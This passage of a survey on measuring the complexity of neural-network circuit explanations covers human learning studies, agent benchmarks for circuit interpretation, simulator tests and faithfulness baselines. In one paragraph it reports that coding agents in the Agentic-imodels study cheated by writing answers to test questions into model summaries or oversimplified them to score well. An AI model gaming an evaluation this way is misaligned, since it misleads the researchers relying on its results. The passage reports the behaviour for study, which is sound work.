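But two of these values are too high. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, and they missed shorter formulas for types III and IV:

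| Type | Feldman's formula | Length | A shorter formula | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | A′(BC)′ + AB′C | 6 | A′C′ + B′C | 4 |
| IV | A′(BC)′ + AB′C′ | 6 | A′(B′ + C′) + B′C′ | 5 |

The lengths are then 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still never go down as the categories get harder, but they no longer explain why people find type II easier than type III, or why types III, IV and V are about equally hard. Estimates of the length of a circuit explanation have the same weakness.

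Feldman's own experiments covered 41 types of category and 215 people. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People were also more accurate when the species was the smaller group of amoebas rather than the larger, although a category and its opposite have the same complexity. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman attributes the rest to unknown strategies and ways of processing the examples, especially in categories with four features.

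Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that minimum description length also accounted well for how people learned a range of two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published alongside Feldman's original results, called those results important but asked how far they would extend beyond Boolean categories.

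Circuit explanations can be much larger than the formulas Feldman tested. His formulas had at most about a dozen letters, while a single line of a decompiled program can contain a matrix with thousands of entries. His participants also had to discover a rule from examples, which is more like working out a circuit than reading about one. Still, his results are some of the best evidence that people find things harder to learn when their shortest descriptions are longer, as long as the code used to write those descriptions suits the material.

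### Seven items

Readers also have to keep parts of an explanation in mind while they work through it. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, who proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a group of things. For example, CIAFBINSA has nine letters but is only three items for someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

By this standard, the 12 nodes of the string-closing circuit are too many to remember separately, but "find the opening quote, copy its type" is only two items. The 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are far too many, but their seven classes might be just few enough. Grouping components by role could therefore help readers even when it leaves the number of edges unchanged.

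Miller's limit applies to remembering items, but a reader following a circuit must also work out how the items affect one another. If the effect of each of seven on-off signals depends on all the others, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations to consider, so a reader can probably handle well under seven interacting signals. Lage and colleagues note that researchers can't determine how short an explanation should be from a memory limit alone, and have to test this on the kind of explanation they want to use.

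### What happens when people read circuits

No published experiment appears to have varied the complexity of circuit explanations and measured how well people followed them. The closest is a study of ELIA, a web application built to make three kinds of analysis easier to understand (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*). One of its pages traces circuits in a 7-billion-parameter language model, showing learned features as nodes in a graph beside a plain-language summary written by another AI model.

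Eighteen computer science students used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of three pages. Even the novices averaged 95 per cent. Prior experience with language models did not correlate significantly with the scores, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that ELIA made the analyses more accessible. But a correlation would have been hard to detect with so few people and such high scores. The questions were also too easy to show which circuits are harder to follow.

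The interviews were more informative. Students often found visualisations, including the main circuit graph, overwhelming when they showed too much at once. They praised the Subnetwork Explorer, which let them look at a small part of the graph, as very clear. This suggests that how much of a circuit a reader sees at once matters as well as its total size.

Other studies have asked people about single units. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes forward-simulation experiments on 80 feature maps, which are groups of units in an image-recognition network. Participants saw example images, then predicted which of two new images would strongly activate the feature map. The researchers recorded response times and confidence as well as accuracy, so the method could be adapted to circuits.

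*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to testing a circuit. It traced how image models recognise abstract ideas through more concrete ones, such as "angry" through "fire". Six people judged how concepts that the researchers had attached to nodes in these circuits related to the abstract ideas. Where a majority agreed on an answer, they judged the connection to be specific in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for mismatched pairs. But participants saw one concept at a time and never had to follow the whole circuit.

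Gao and colleagues seem to have published the only figure for the total effort a circuit takes, which was roughly one researcher-day for each of three circuits. They chose circuits that looked simple, and the day included removing unnecessary nodes by hand and checking each description by changing activations in the model. Because the figure is the same for all three circuits, we can't tell from it whether the one with more edges, roles or steps took longer.

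### A study that could test the measures

A better experiment would use circuits that have the same number of edges but differ in other ways. Suppose each circuit takes eight digits as input and has seven components that each combine two digits into one. The components could form a tree, in which four combine the inputs in pairs, two combine those results and one produces the output. Or they could form a chain, in which each component after the first combines the previous result with one new digit.

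The components could also differ in what they do. In half of the circuits, all seven would perform the same operation, such as finding the difference between two digits. In the other half, they would perform a mixture of four operations. This gives four kinds of circuit:

| Circuit | Edges | Inputs per component | Composition depth | Roles | Results to remember at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
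| Tree, one operation | 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tree, four operations | 15 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chain, one operation | 15 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain, four operations | 15 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If only edge count matters, people should find the four circuits equally hard. If the number of roles matters, the circuits with four operations should take longer. The comparison between trees and chains is more interesting because composition depth and memory load lead to opposite predictions. The chain is deeper, but a reader working through it needs to remember only the latest result. In the tree, the reader has to remember up to three results at once, even when doing the steps in the best order. If people did better with chains, researchers would have a reason to measure memory load instead of depth.

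The main experiment should avoid operations that allow shortcuts. For example, if every component passed on the larger of its two digits, readers would soon notice that the whole circuit finds the largest of the eight digits, and they would stop following the steps. A separate condition could include such operations to test whether people find a circuit easier when it reduces to a very short program. Some operations are also harder than others, so different participants should get different ones in the single-operation circuits.

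Each explanation would consist of a diagram and a sentence about each component. The researchers could build the circuits to match their explanations, so that every explanation was completely faithful. Participants would practise until they got, say, five predictions in a row right, and the time this took would be their learning time. They would then predict outputs for new inputs, and for circuits with one component disabled. The researchers would record accuracy and response time, and ask how hard each circuit felt. They would also ask participants to describe in their own words what the circuit does, since Baer and colleagues found that accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate description.

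*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a similar prediction task, with a comparison group that gets no explanation. This group matters more for real circuits, where people could guess the output from the task. The review also suggests asking people to use an explanation to propose fixes for a model's errors, which would test whether they can apply what they have learned.

Baer and colleagues' experiment suggests roughly how many people such a study would need. They calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. But scores in the group with perfect heatmaps varied more than they had assumed, with a standard deviation of 24 points instead of 17. Having every participant read all four kinds of circuit, in random order, would be more efficient because differences between people would largely cancel out.

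Participants need no knowledge of neural networks to work with the artificial circuits, so the researchers could recruit them online. A second stage with real circuits would be harder to run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that human studies are expensive and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in other fields, or the reverse. The second stage should therefore include both specialists and people who have just learned the basics. Beginners could prepare with a tool such as the interactive visualisation in *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which, in a study with 90 participants, helped non-experts understand how transformers work.

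Gao and colleagues have released the pruned circuits from all their sparse models, so the second stage could use their 20 Python tasks. The researchers would calculate each circuit's edge count, description length, number of roles and composition depth, then see which best predicted readers' times and mistakes on circuits left out of the analysis. Someone would first need to write an accurate explanation of each circuit. Gao and colleagues didn't interpret 17 of the tasks by hand, and at one researcher-day each, these would take more than three working weeks. They would probably take longer, because Gao and colleagues started with circuits that looked simple and the rest may be harder to explain.

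## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but an AI model can read hundreds of circuit explanations for a few dollars. Researchers could therefore measure an explanation's difficulty by a model's accuracy, the number of attempts it makes or the tokens it uses.

Researchers could ask an AI agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results) to work out what the parts of a bare circuit do. This would measure how hard the circuit is to explain. They could also ask a model to predict the network's behaviour from a finished explanation, which would measure how hard the explanation is to use. These two difficulties can differ a lot. For example, the integral that Yip and colleagues found in an MLP layer was probably hard to discover, but it takes one line to state.

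### An agent that explains circuits

Khan and colleagues tested agents on their 84 circuits, which have 163 labelled components. The transformers are semi-synthetic: each began as a compiled RASP program, and further training made its weights look more natural while keeping every component's job the same. The agent gets the location of the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, then studies one component at a time:

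1. **Observation.** It decides what to look at, such as attention patterns, writes code to collect the data and summarises the results.
2. **Hypothesis.** It proposes a role for the component.
3. **Validation.** It designs an intervention, such as swapping in an activation from another input, runs it and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.

If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent goes back to step 2. After three rounds without success, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative answer. After studying every component, it gives each one a role tag and a short description, and describes the whole circuit's task.

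| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct tasks | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because most attention heads in the benchmark are aggregators and most MLP layers are mappers. Tagging every head and MLP layer that way would get 64 per cent of the tags right without running anything.

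The task scores have a different weakness, because an agent can often infer the task from the examples. It is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found in the circuit. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without the three-step loop. It identified 77 per cent of the tasks, the same as the structured agent using the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The quality of the descriptions is probably the best guide to how well an agent understood a circuit, and no model scored above 0.59.

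Two AI models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. To check these grades, two people graded 68 component descriptions and 40 task descriptions. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the two people was 0.83 for components and 0.96 for tasks. Kappa between the human and AI grades was 0.76 and 0.80, so AI grading seems good enough for final answers. Agreement was much lower on whether a validation plan tested its hypothesis (0.37 between the people, 0.44 between human and AI grades).

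### Hard circuits and broken code

An agent may fail because the circuit is hard to understand or because the agent's code crashed. Almost half of GPT-5.4's code runs failed. Across the four models, common errors included mixing up array shapes, misusing library functions and forgetting to store the result. These errors have little to do with how hard the circuit is.

Khan and colleagues graded each step separately by hand for 17 components. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all scored 1.94 for proposing hypotheses that fitted their observations. GPT-5.4 scored highest for its validation plans, at 1.71, compared with 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. But on the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Gemini or Claude because so many of its tests failed to run. Counting unresolved components would therefore make the same circuits look harder with GPT-5.4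 than with Claude.

One solution is to count only the attempts in which the code ran. Another is to remove the need for the model to write code. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared a similar agent with a one-shot system, in which the same model interprets the results of a standard set of experiments in a single pass. The two did about equally well on six published circuits. The one-shot system can't fail because of its own code, but it is limited to the standard experiments.

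### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers. The circuit has ten components. Five attention heads carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, and the other five are later heads and MLP layers. Four of those later components are decoys. Their outputs point towards the right answer, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority decided:

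| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but on this circuit it often wrongly described correlations with the answer as causes. Someone using Gemini as the reader would conclude that this circuit is far harder than the benchmark circuits, but someone using Claude would not.

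The case study also provides weak evidence that the number of attempts can reflect real difficulty. One head carries the second number, and ablating it reduces accuracy from 100 to 37 per cent. Claude explained it in one round. Another head carries the third number, but matters only when two stronger heads are missing. Claude first took it for a main route, found that ablating it changed nothing, and identified it as a backup in the second round. A person would probably find the backup head harder too. But these are only two components, and the researchers chose them as illustrations.

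### What token counts measure

Claude used about 37 million tokens on the 84 benchmark circuits, almost three times as many as Gemini's 13 million, while GPT-5.4 used about 19 million. The average cost per circuit was $1.76 for Claude, $0.92 for GPT-5.4 and $0.40 for Gemini. Over 90 per cent of Claude's tokens were input, so the total is a poor measure of how much reasoning a circuit required.

Khan and colleagues don't break down accuracy, attempts or tokens by circuit size. The circuits have between one and ten components, with an average of 1.94, so there are probably too few large ones for a reliable comparison. Because the agent studies one component at a time, its total attempts and tokens would also tend to rise with the number of components, even if each one were trivial.

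*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives a clearer example of this problem. In it, GPT-5 mini sorted the features in a circuit into groups with related meanings, which can take a researcher one to two hours. The cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of features, from about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features to 60 cents for about 585, so a token count of this kind adds little to a node count.

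On 15 circuits, Patel and colleagues first gave the model only the 50 most influential features and then all of them. The average number of features it placed in groups rose from 27 to 208, but the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. A count of distinct roles should stay this stable if most of the extra features repeat roles already on the list. However, some of the stability comes from the instructions, which told the model to add new groups only rarely after the first 50 features. The groups were also too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic circuits.

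### Circuits the agent has read about

A circuit can look easy because the agent has memorized the paper about it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. Without running any experiments, it listed the three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. GPT-5, which graded the agent's answers, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

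Any reliance on memory was easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the circuit, most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and it still made mistakes. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance barely changed until the scrambled results made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain Claude's success, but its performance under moderate noise could come either from memory or from an ability to detect the pattern in noisy results.

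Good guesses cause a similar problem. Claude didn't recognise a published circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but from one example prompt it often guessed an explanation broadly like the published one. A circuit that works in the obvious way would then seem easy to interpret, even if its wiring were complex.

The published answers used to grade an agent aren't always right. Earlier researchers labelled one attention head in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that rejected the label would lose marks, even though its description may be better.

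One proposed test needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On this test, the experts' groups beat random ones on all five circuits, and the agent's groups usually scored between the two. Khan and colleagues avoid the problem of models recalling published answers in their benchmark by using obscure programs and leaving out the two indirect object identification tasks.

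### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

The more relevant test of an explanation's complexity is whether a model can use it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. One model describes a group of neurons in a circuit. A simulator model then reads the description and predicts which input tokens drive the group and how the group affects the possible outputs. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

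For a circuit that names the capital of the state containing Dallas, an expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on inputs and 0.65 on outputs, and the AI's scored 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison is biased towards the AI because Arora and colleagues kept the best-scoring of 20 AI descriptions for each group. For outputs, the same model also wrote and read the AI's descriptions, so they may have suited that reader well. Since the simulator predicts the behaviour of one group at a time, the test doesn't measure how hard it is to follow the whole circuit.

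*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whole statistical models for tabular data rather than circuits. A language model reads a printed summary of the statistical model and answers questions such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input, or which input would produce a given output. It answered 69 per cent of questions correctly for a linear regression and 17 per cent for TabPFN, a black-box model that predicts much better. Scores from two other language models correlated at 0.83 and 0.85 with the originals, so what is hard for one language model is largely hard for the others.

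The form of the summary mattered as well as its content. In one example, the reader could calculate an output from an equation but couldn't work backwards from an output to an input, although the equation contained the information needed for both. Description length would not capture this difficulty.

Singh and colleagues also had coding agents design new statistical models to score well on this test. Some cheated by writing answers to the test questions into the summary. Others made the summary simpler than the calculation behind it, for example by printing a single slope for a curve. Anyone who optimises circuit explanations for a model reader should expect the same tricks, and would need to use new questions and check separately that the explanations are faithful to the circuit.

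A simulator can also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, including one that guesses occupations from biographies. The classifier being predicted was wrong on half of the test items, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw only the names of the classes scored over 70 per cent, and explanations added little. For one set of occupations, one explanation gave words such as "professor" as evidence against the label "dentist", while another gave words such as "teeth" as evidence for it. Simulators scored the same on average with both.

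Hiding the class names created another problem, because the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed which name belonged to which hidden label. Poché and colleagues recommend adding such a leak as a baseline, using several simulators and testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong. They tested only models without reasoning, up to 15 billion parameters in size, and larger models may make better use of explanations. The stray-bracket test suggested for human readers of circuit explanations would also suit model readers.

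### Would people find the same circuits hard?

A model reader is useful only if roughly the same explanations are hard for it and for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as established that simulation scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. But Baer and colleagues found that such judgements are only weakly related to how well people predict a model, so the correlation is not strong evidence that the same explanations are hard for both.

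Studies of response times are more encouraging. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a comparison across seven kinds of reasoning task, in which the number of reasoning tokens a model used correlated with people's response times, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.89. Some of this could reflect longer questions, which take everyone more time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) therefore controlled for length, and still found a highly significant correlation for GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models. Any study of circuit explanations should do the same, or it may measure only how long the explanations are.

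Replacing one model with another could change which explanations look hardest, as well as making them all look easier. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that people take significantly longer on sums that involve carrying when the numbers are written in digits, but not when they are written in words. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced this pattern better than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

Models will keep improving, so a circuit that takes three attempts today may take one next year. Researchers could keep using one open-weight model as a fixed reader, but the only one Khan and colleagues tested, Qwen-3-Coder, was by far the weakest model in their study. They could instead test every new model on the same set of reference circuits and report difficulty relative to those. Ratios would probably be more useful than differences, since token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty in *GIM* (2026),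 a benchmark of reasoning tasks.

However good language models get, they will still differ from people in being able to look back at any line of the prompt, while a person has to keep intermediate results in mind. The tree and chain circuits proposed for human readers could test how much this matters. If people found trees harder because they have more to remember, and models spent the same number of tokens on both, token counts would miss a large part of human effort. Nobody appears to have given the same circuit explanations to people and to models and compared the effort each needed.

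## How can two explanations be compared fairly?

Leaving things out of an explanation can lower its complexity score, and an empty explanation scores lowest, whether a formula, a person or a language model does the scoring. A low score may therefore belong to a clear account of a network or to a false one. Before comparing the complexity of two explanations, we need to know that they are about equally faithful, and that the test of faithfulness was hard enough to catch a false one.

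### Fixing the level of faithfulness

Researchers usually set a minimum level of faithfulness and compare the simplest explanations that reach it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats this as a rate–distortion problem, like compressing a recording as far as possible without exceeding a set amount of error. Researchers can measure the error on ordinary inputs alone or also while they intervene on the model. Including interventions makes the test stricter, because an explanation could fit the model's normal activity and still be wrong about what causes what.

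The chosen level can decide which explanation wins. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued the training of GPT-2 small in two ways. One copy trained normally. The other trained adversarially, which means that the training procedure kept nudging the token embeddings in whichever direction hurt the model most, so that it learned to resist such nudges. Both copies still got over 99 per cent of indirect object prompts right. Elimadi then ranked each model's edges and recorded how many it took to reach each level of faithfulness:

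| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, normal training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Edges, adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70 per cent, the normal model's circuit is half the size of the adversarially trained model's. At 95 per cent, it is eight times larger and includes about half of the model's edges. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so circuits that tied may differ slightly in size. The other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks also had smaller circuits than the normal model at 90 and 95 per cent.

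Elimadi argues that nothing below 85 per cent faithfulness is a circuit, which would decide the comparison in favour of adversarial training. But other researchers accept 80 per cent, and reporting a single size for each model would hide the fact that the ranking reverses with the threshold. Averaging over the faithfulness curve hides this too. The area under the curve is 0.87 for the normal model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, which makes the normal model look simpler. It is better to report the whole curve, as Gao and colleagues did for task loss.

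If one model needs more nodes at every level on the curve, the choice of level doesn't matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) comes close to this case with vision transformers that had lost 70 or 90 per cent of their weights. Varying a search setting over a fourfold range shrank the original model's circuits from 20.6 to 7.5 per cent of its nodes, and the sparser models' circuits were larger throughout. The differences were small, mostly a percentage point or two, but they show that a network can have far fewer weights without having simpler circuits.

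A fixed threshold can also leave nothing to compare. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran circuit discovery with 15,840 defensible combinations of search objective, ablation method, prompts and faithfulness metric, and in 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold. This happened far more often with some metrics than with others, so a comparison of only the circuits that pass will mostly reflect the lenient metrics.

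### Small circuits that mislead

Equal faithfulness scores mean little if the test is weak. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits of the same size that the same search method had found in the same model. Sometimes the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out tests. In those cases, the search had found a better circuit, but researchers choosing by faithfulness score would have rejected it.

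A 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work, using small language models trained on simple stories, raises similar doubts about their pruning method. On two of its three tasks, weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further tests suggested that these circuits could misrepresent the models.

One test compared a real task with a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. The real task was to continue a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one, and a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. The nonsense task replaced "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". Pruning still produced a circuit that was over 95 per cent accurate, with only about 30 nodes.

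Two other tests compared the same parts before and after pruning. One attention head attended back to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were close to zero everywhere except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

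The last test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him", for Leo. Every prompt used during pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were small and accurate on the pruning prompts but gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, so they were following a different rule from the model's.

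These results don't apply directly to the string-closing circuit. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Pruning also reduced the size of the activations, and layer normalisation then amplified the few signals that were left. Freezing this scaling made circuits much larger and didn't fix the problem, since they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

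Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a model into an unusual state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That seems right for an ablation picked at random, but a pruning algorithm tries many ablations and keeps the ones that help. Their evidence from unpruned models is stronger. They predicted from their account of the bracket-counting circuit that the full model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, which would be unlikely if the mechanism were only a product of pruning.

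To check for invented circuits, *MechRL* tests whether a circuit contains the components that people had already identified, whether the behaviour collapses without it, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. The last check is easy to pass because the random circuit was not selected by a search. A fairer baseline is to run the same search on a task where there is nothing to find, such as the nonsense task.

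*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such baselines for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis detected responses to emotional scenes in the brain of a dead fish. The paper suggests applying the whole method to networks with randomised weights. Twenty of these are enough for a significance test at the 5 per cent level, because the *p*-value is 1/21 if the real network beats them all. For complexity, it would be useful to compare the size of the circuit the search needs for a nonsense task with the size it needs for the real one. In the replication, the circuit for the nonsense task was only about three times larger.

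### Many explanations of one behaviour

Even a perfect score on a strict test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logic gates and checked every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It contained 85 different circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own.

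The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one very simple behaviour. They also did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, even when they intervened on the network to test the match.

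As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* similarly reports that wider layers and simpler tasks led to more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

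These are toy networks with far more capacity than their tasks need, and large language models might be different. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the comparison. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an explanation because it has one more node than a completely different one. Explanations can also tie exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any measure that ignores labels would score them equally. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

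Comparing the complexity of two models using one circuit from each can therefore mislead. Researchers should repeat the search and report the range of scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests doing this with at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. Its rough guideline is that a circuit is stable if pairs of searches share, on average, more than 80 per cent of their combined edges. The copying circuits that ACDC found in Pythia-1.4b shared only about 38 per cent. A complexity score can still be stable when the circuit isn't, if all the alternative circuits are about the same size.

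Testing more inputs also narrows the range of explanations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model on one input by chance, just as two very different curves can cross at a point. Adding edges may then worsen the match before improving it.

### Attacking an explanation

An explanation can also pass an ordinary ablation test without explaining anything. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a lookup table that does this and can be built without looking inside the network. The table has a separate made-up component for each input, plus a leftover component that makes all the components sum to the network's real parameters. No input is supposed to need the leftover component.

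We can detect the trick by keeping more components than an input supposedly needs. Suppose the table has one component for input *x*₁ and another for *x*₂. If *x*₁ really doesn't need the second component, keeping it should not change the output. But keeping it adds unrelated parameters to the network, which will almost certainly change the output on *x*₁. The method therefore requires that the output stay the same whichever combination of unneeded components we remove.

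This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviours. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the components needed for two inputs, a network built from both sets should still handle both inputs. With the lookup table, the single-input explanations would interfere with one another.

There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers attack the decomposition. They start with some combination of partial ablations, restricted to the subcomponents that the method marks as unneeded, and adjust it step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. They measured the damage as the KL divergence from the original model's output:

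| Attack steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's output still made some sense. After 320 steps, it had almost nothing to do with the original, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents clearly matter a lot.

The researchers don't think an explanation has to survive every attack, because a strong enough attacker can break even a good one by adding up small amounts of random noise from parts that do almost nothing. But with too little robustness, explanations of single inputs can't be combined. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people will want to perform in practice, and on which inputs, and requiring that the explanation be unlikely to fail on those. They also suspect that much more robustness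 is possible than they achieved.

This answer is sensible for someone with a definite use in mind, but it makes comparisons harder. The average of 205 subcomponents per token describes a decomposition with a certain level of robustness. Another decomposition that needed 150 would be simpler only if it were as robust to an equally strong attack.

Differences in training can also make a comparison unfair. The same paper compares its method with transcoders, which replace a model's MLP layers with wider, sparser substitutes. Its method gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity under three ways of counting: active parts per module, active parts per MLP layer, and parameters in the active parts. But it had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers tried a range of matching objectives, their method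 no longer consistently beat the transcoders, although its performance held up better when it was tested on an objective it hadn't been trained for.

### Scoring the string-closing circuit

We can see how far the measures can disagree by scoring the string-closing circuit on all of them and then changing its design. In the original, an MLP layer turns the opening quote into a detector signal and a type signal, and one attention head uses both signals. Suppose we replaced both the layer and the head with two attention heads. One attends to double quotes and writes a positive number to channel 83, and the other attends to single quotes and writes a negative number there. Each head writes almost nothing if there is no quote of its kind. This could work because the model already stores the two kinds of quote in separate channels, as OpenAI notes.

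| Measure | Original | Two heads | Source for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, attention channels, and residual reads and writes | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 9 nodes, 6 edges | Gao and colleagues |
| The same, with each residual channel counted once and query and key together | 9 nodes | 7 nodes | OpenAI |
| Whole heads and MLP layers, with separate query, key and value inputs | 2 nodes, 4 edges | 2 nodes, 6 edges | Own calculation |
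| Edges attached to the main components | 41 | Unknown | Gao and colleagues |
| Bits to name the edges and give their weights | 295 | 199 | Own calculation |
| Lines of D-RASP | 6 | 7 | Own calculation |
| Distinct roles | 3 | 1 | Own calculation |
| Composition depth, in components | 2 | 1 | Gao and colleagues |
| Proof length and unexplained dimensionality | No figure exists | No figure exists | |
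| Time and accuracy of human or AI readers | No figure exists | No figure exists | |

All the numbers for the two-head version are own calculations, since nobody has built it.

The bits come from a simple code that identifies the 9 weights and gives their values. The model has 118 million parameters, according to *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, OpenAI's guide to the code and models it released. Picking out 9 of them takes log₂ C(118,000,000, 9) ≈ 223 bits, and giving each weight in 8 bits adds 72, for a total of about 295. This ignores constant terms, such as the one that produces the constant query. The total is higher than the 160 to 196 bits calculated earlier because that code left out the weights' values and assumed that the receiver knew which weights in the model were nonzero.

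Nobody has decompiled this circuit, but a D-RASP program for it could look like this:

```
1. quote = element_wise_op(token)
2. kind = element_wise_op(token)
3. match = select(query: constant, key: quote)
4. found = aggregate(scores: match, values: kind)
5. outputs = project(found)
6. prediction = softmax(outputs)
```

The two-head version needs a `select`, an `aggregate` and a `project` for each head, plus the last line. A four-line program could give the same answers as either version by using `token` as both the key and the value in a single head. That program would match neither mechanism, so it counts as an explanation only if the faithfulness test doesn't cover the internal steps.

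The three roles in the original are detecting a quote, classifying it, and finding and copying its type. In the other version, both heads do the same job for different tokens, so they count as one role. Someone who counted "find a double quote" and "find a single quote" separately would get two roles.

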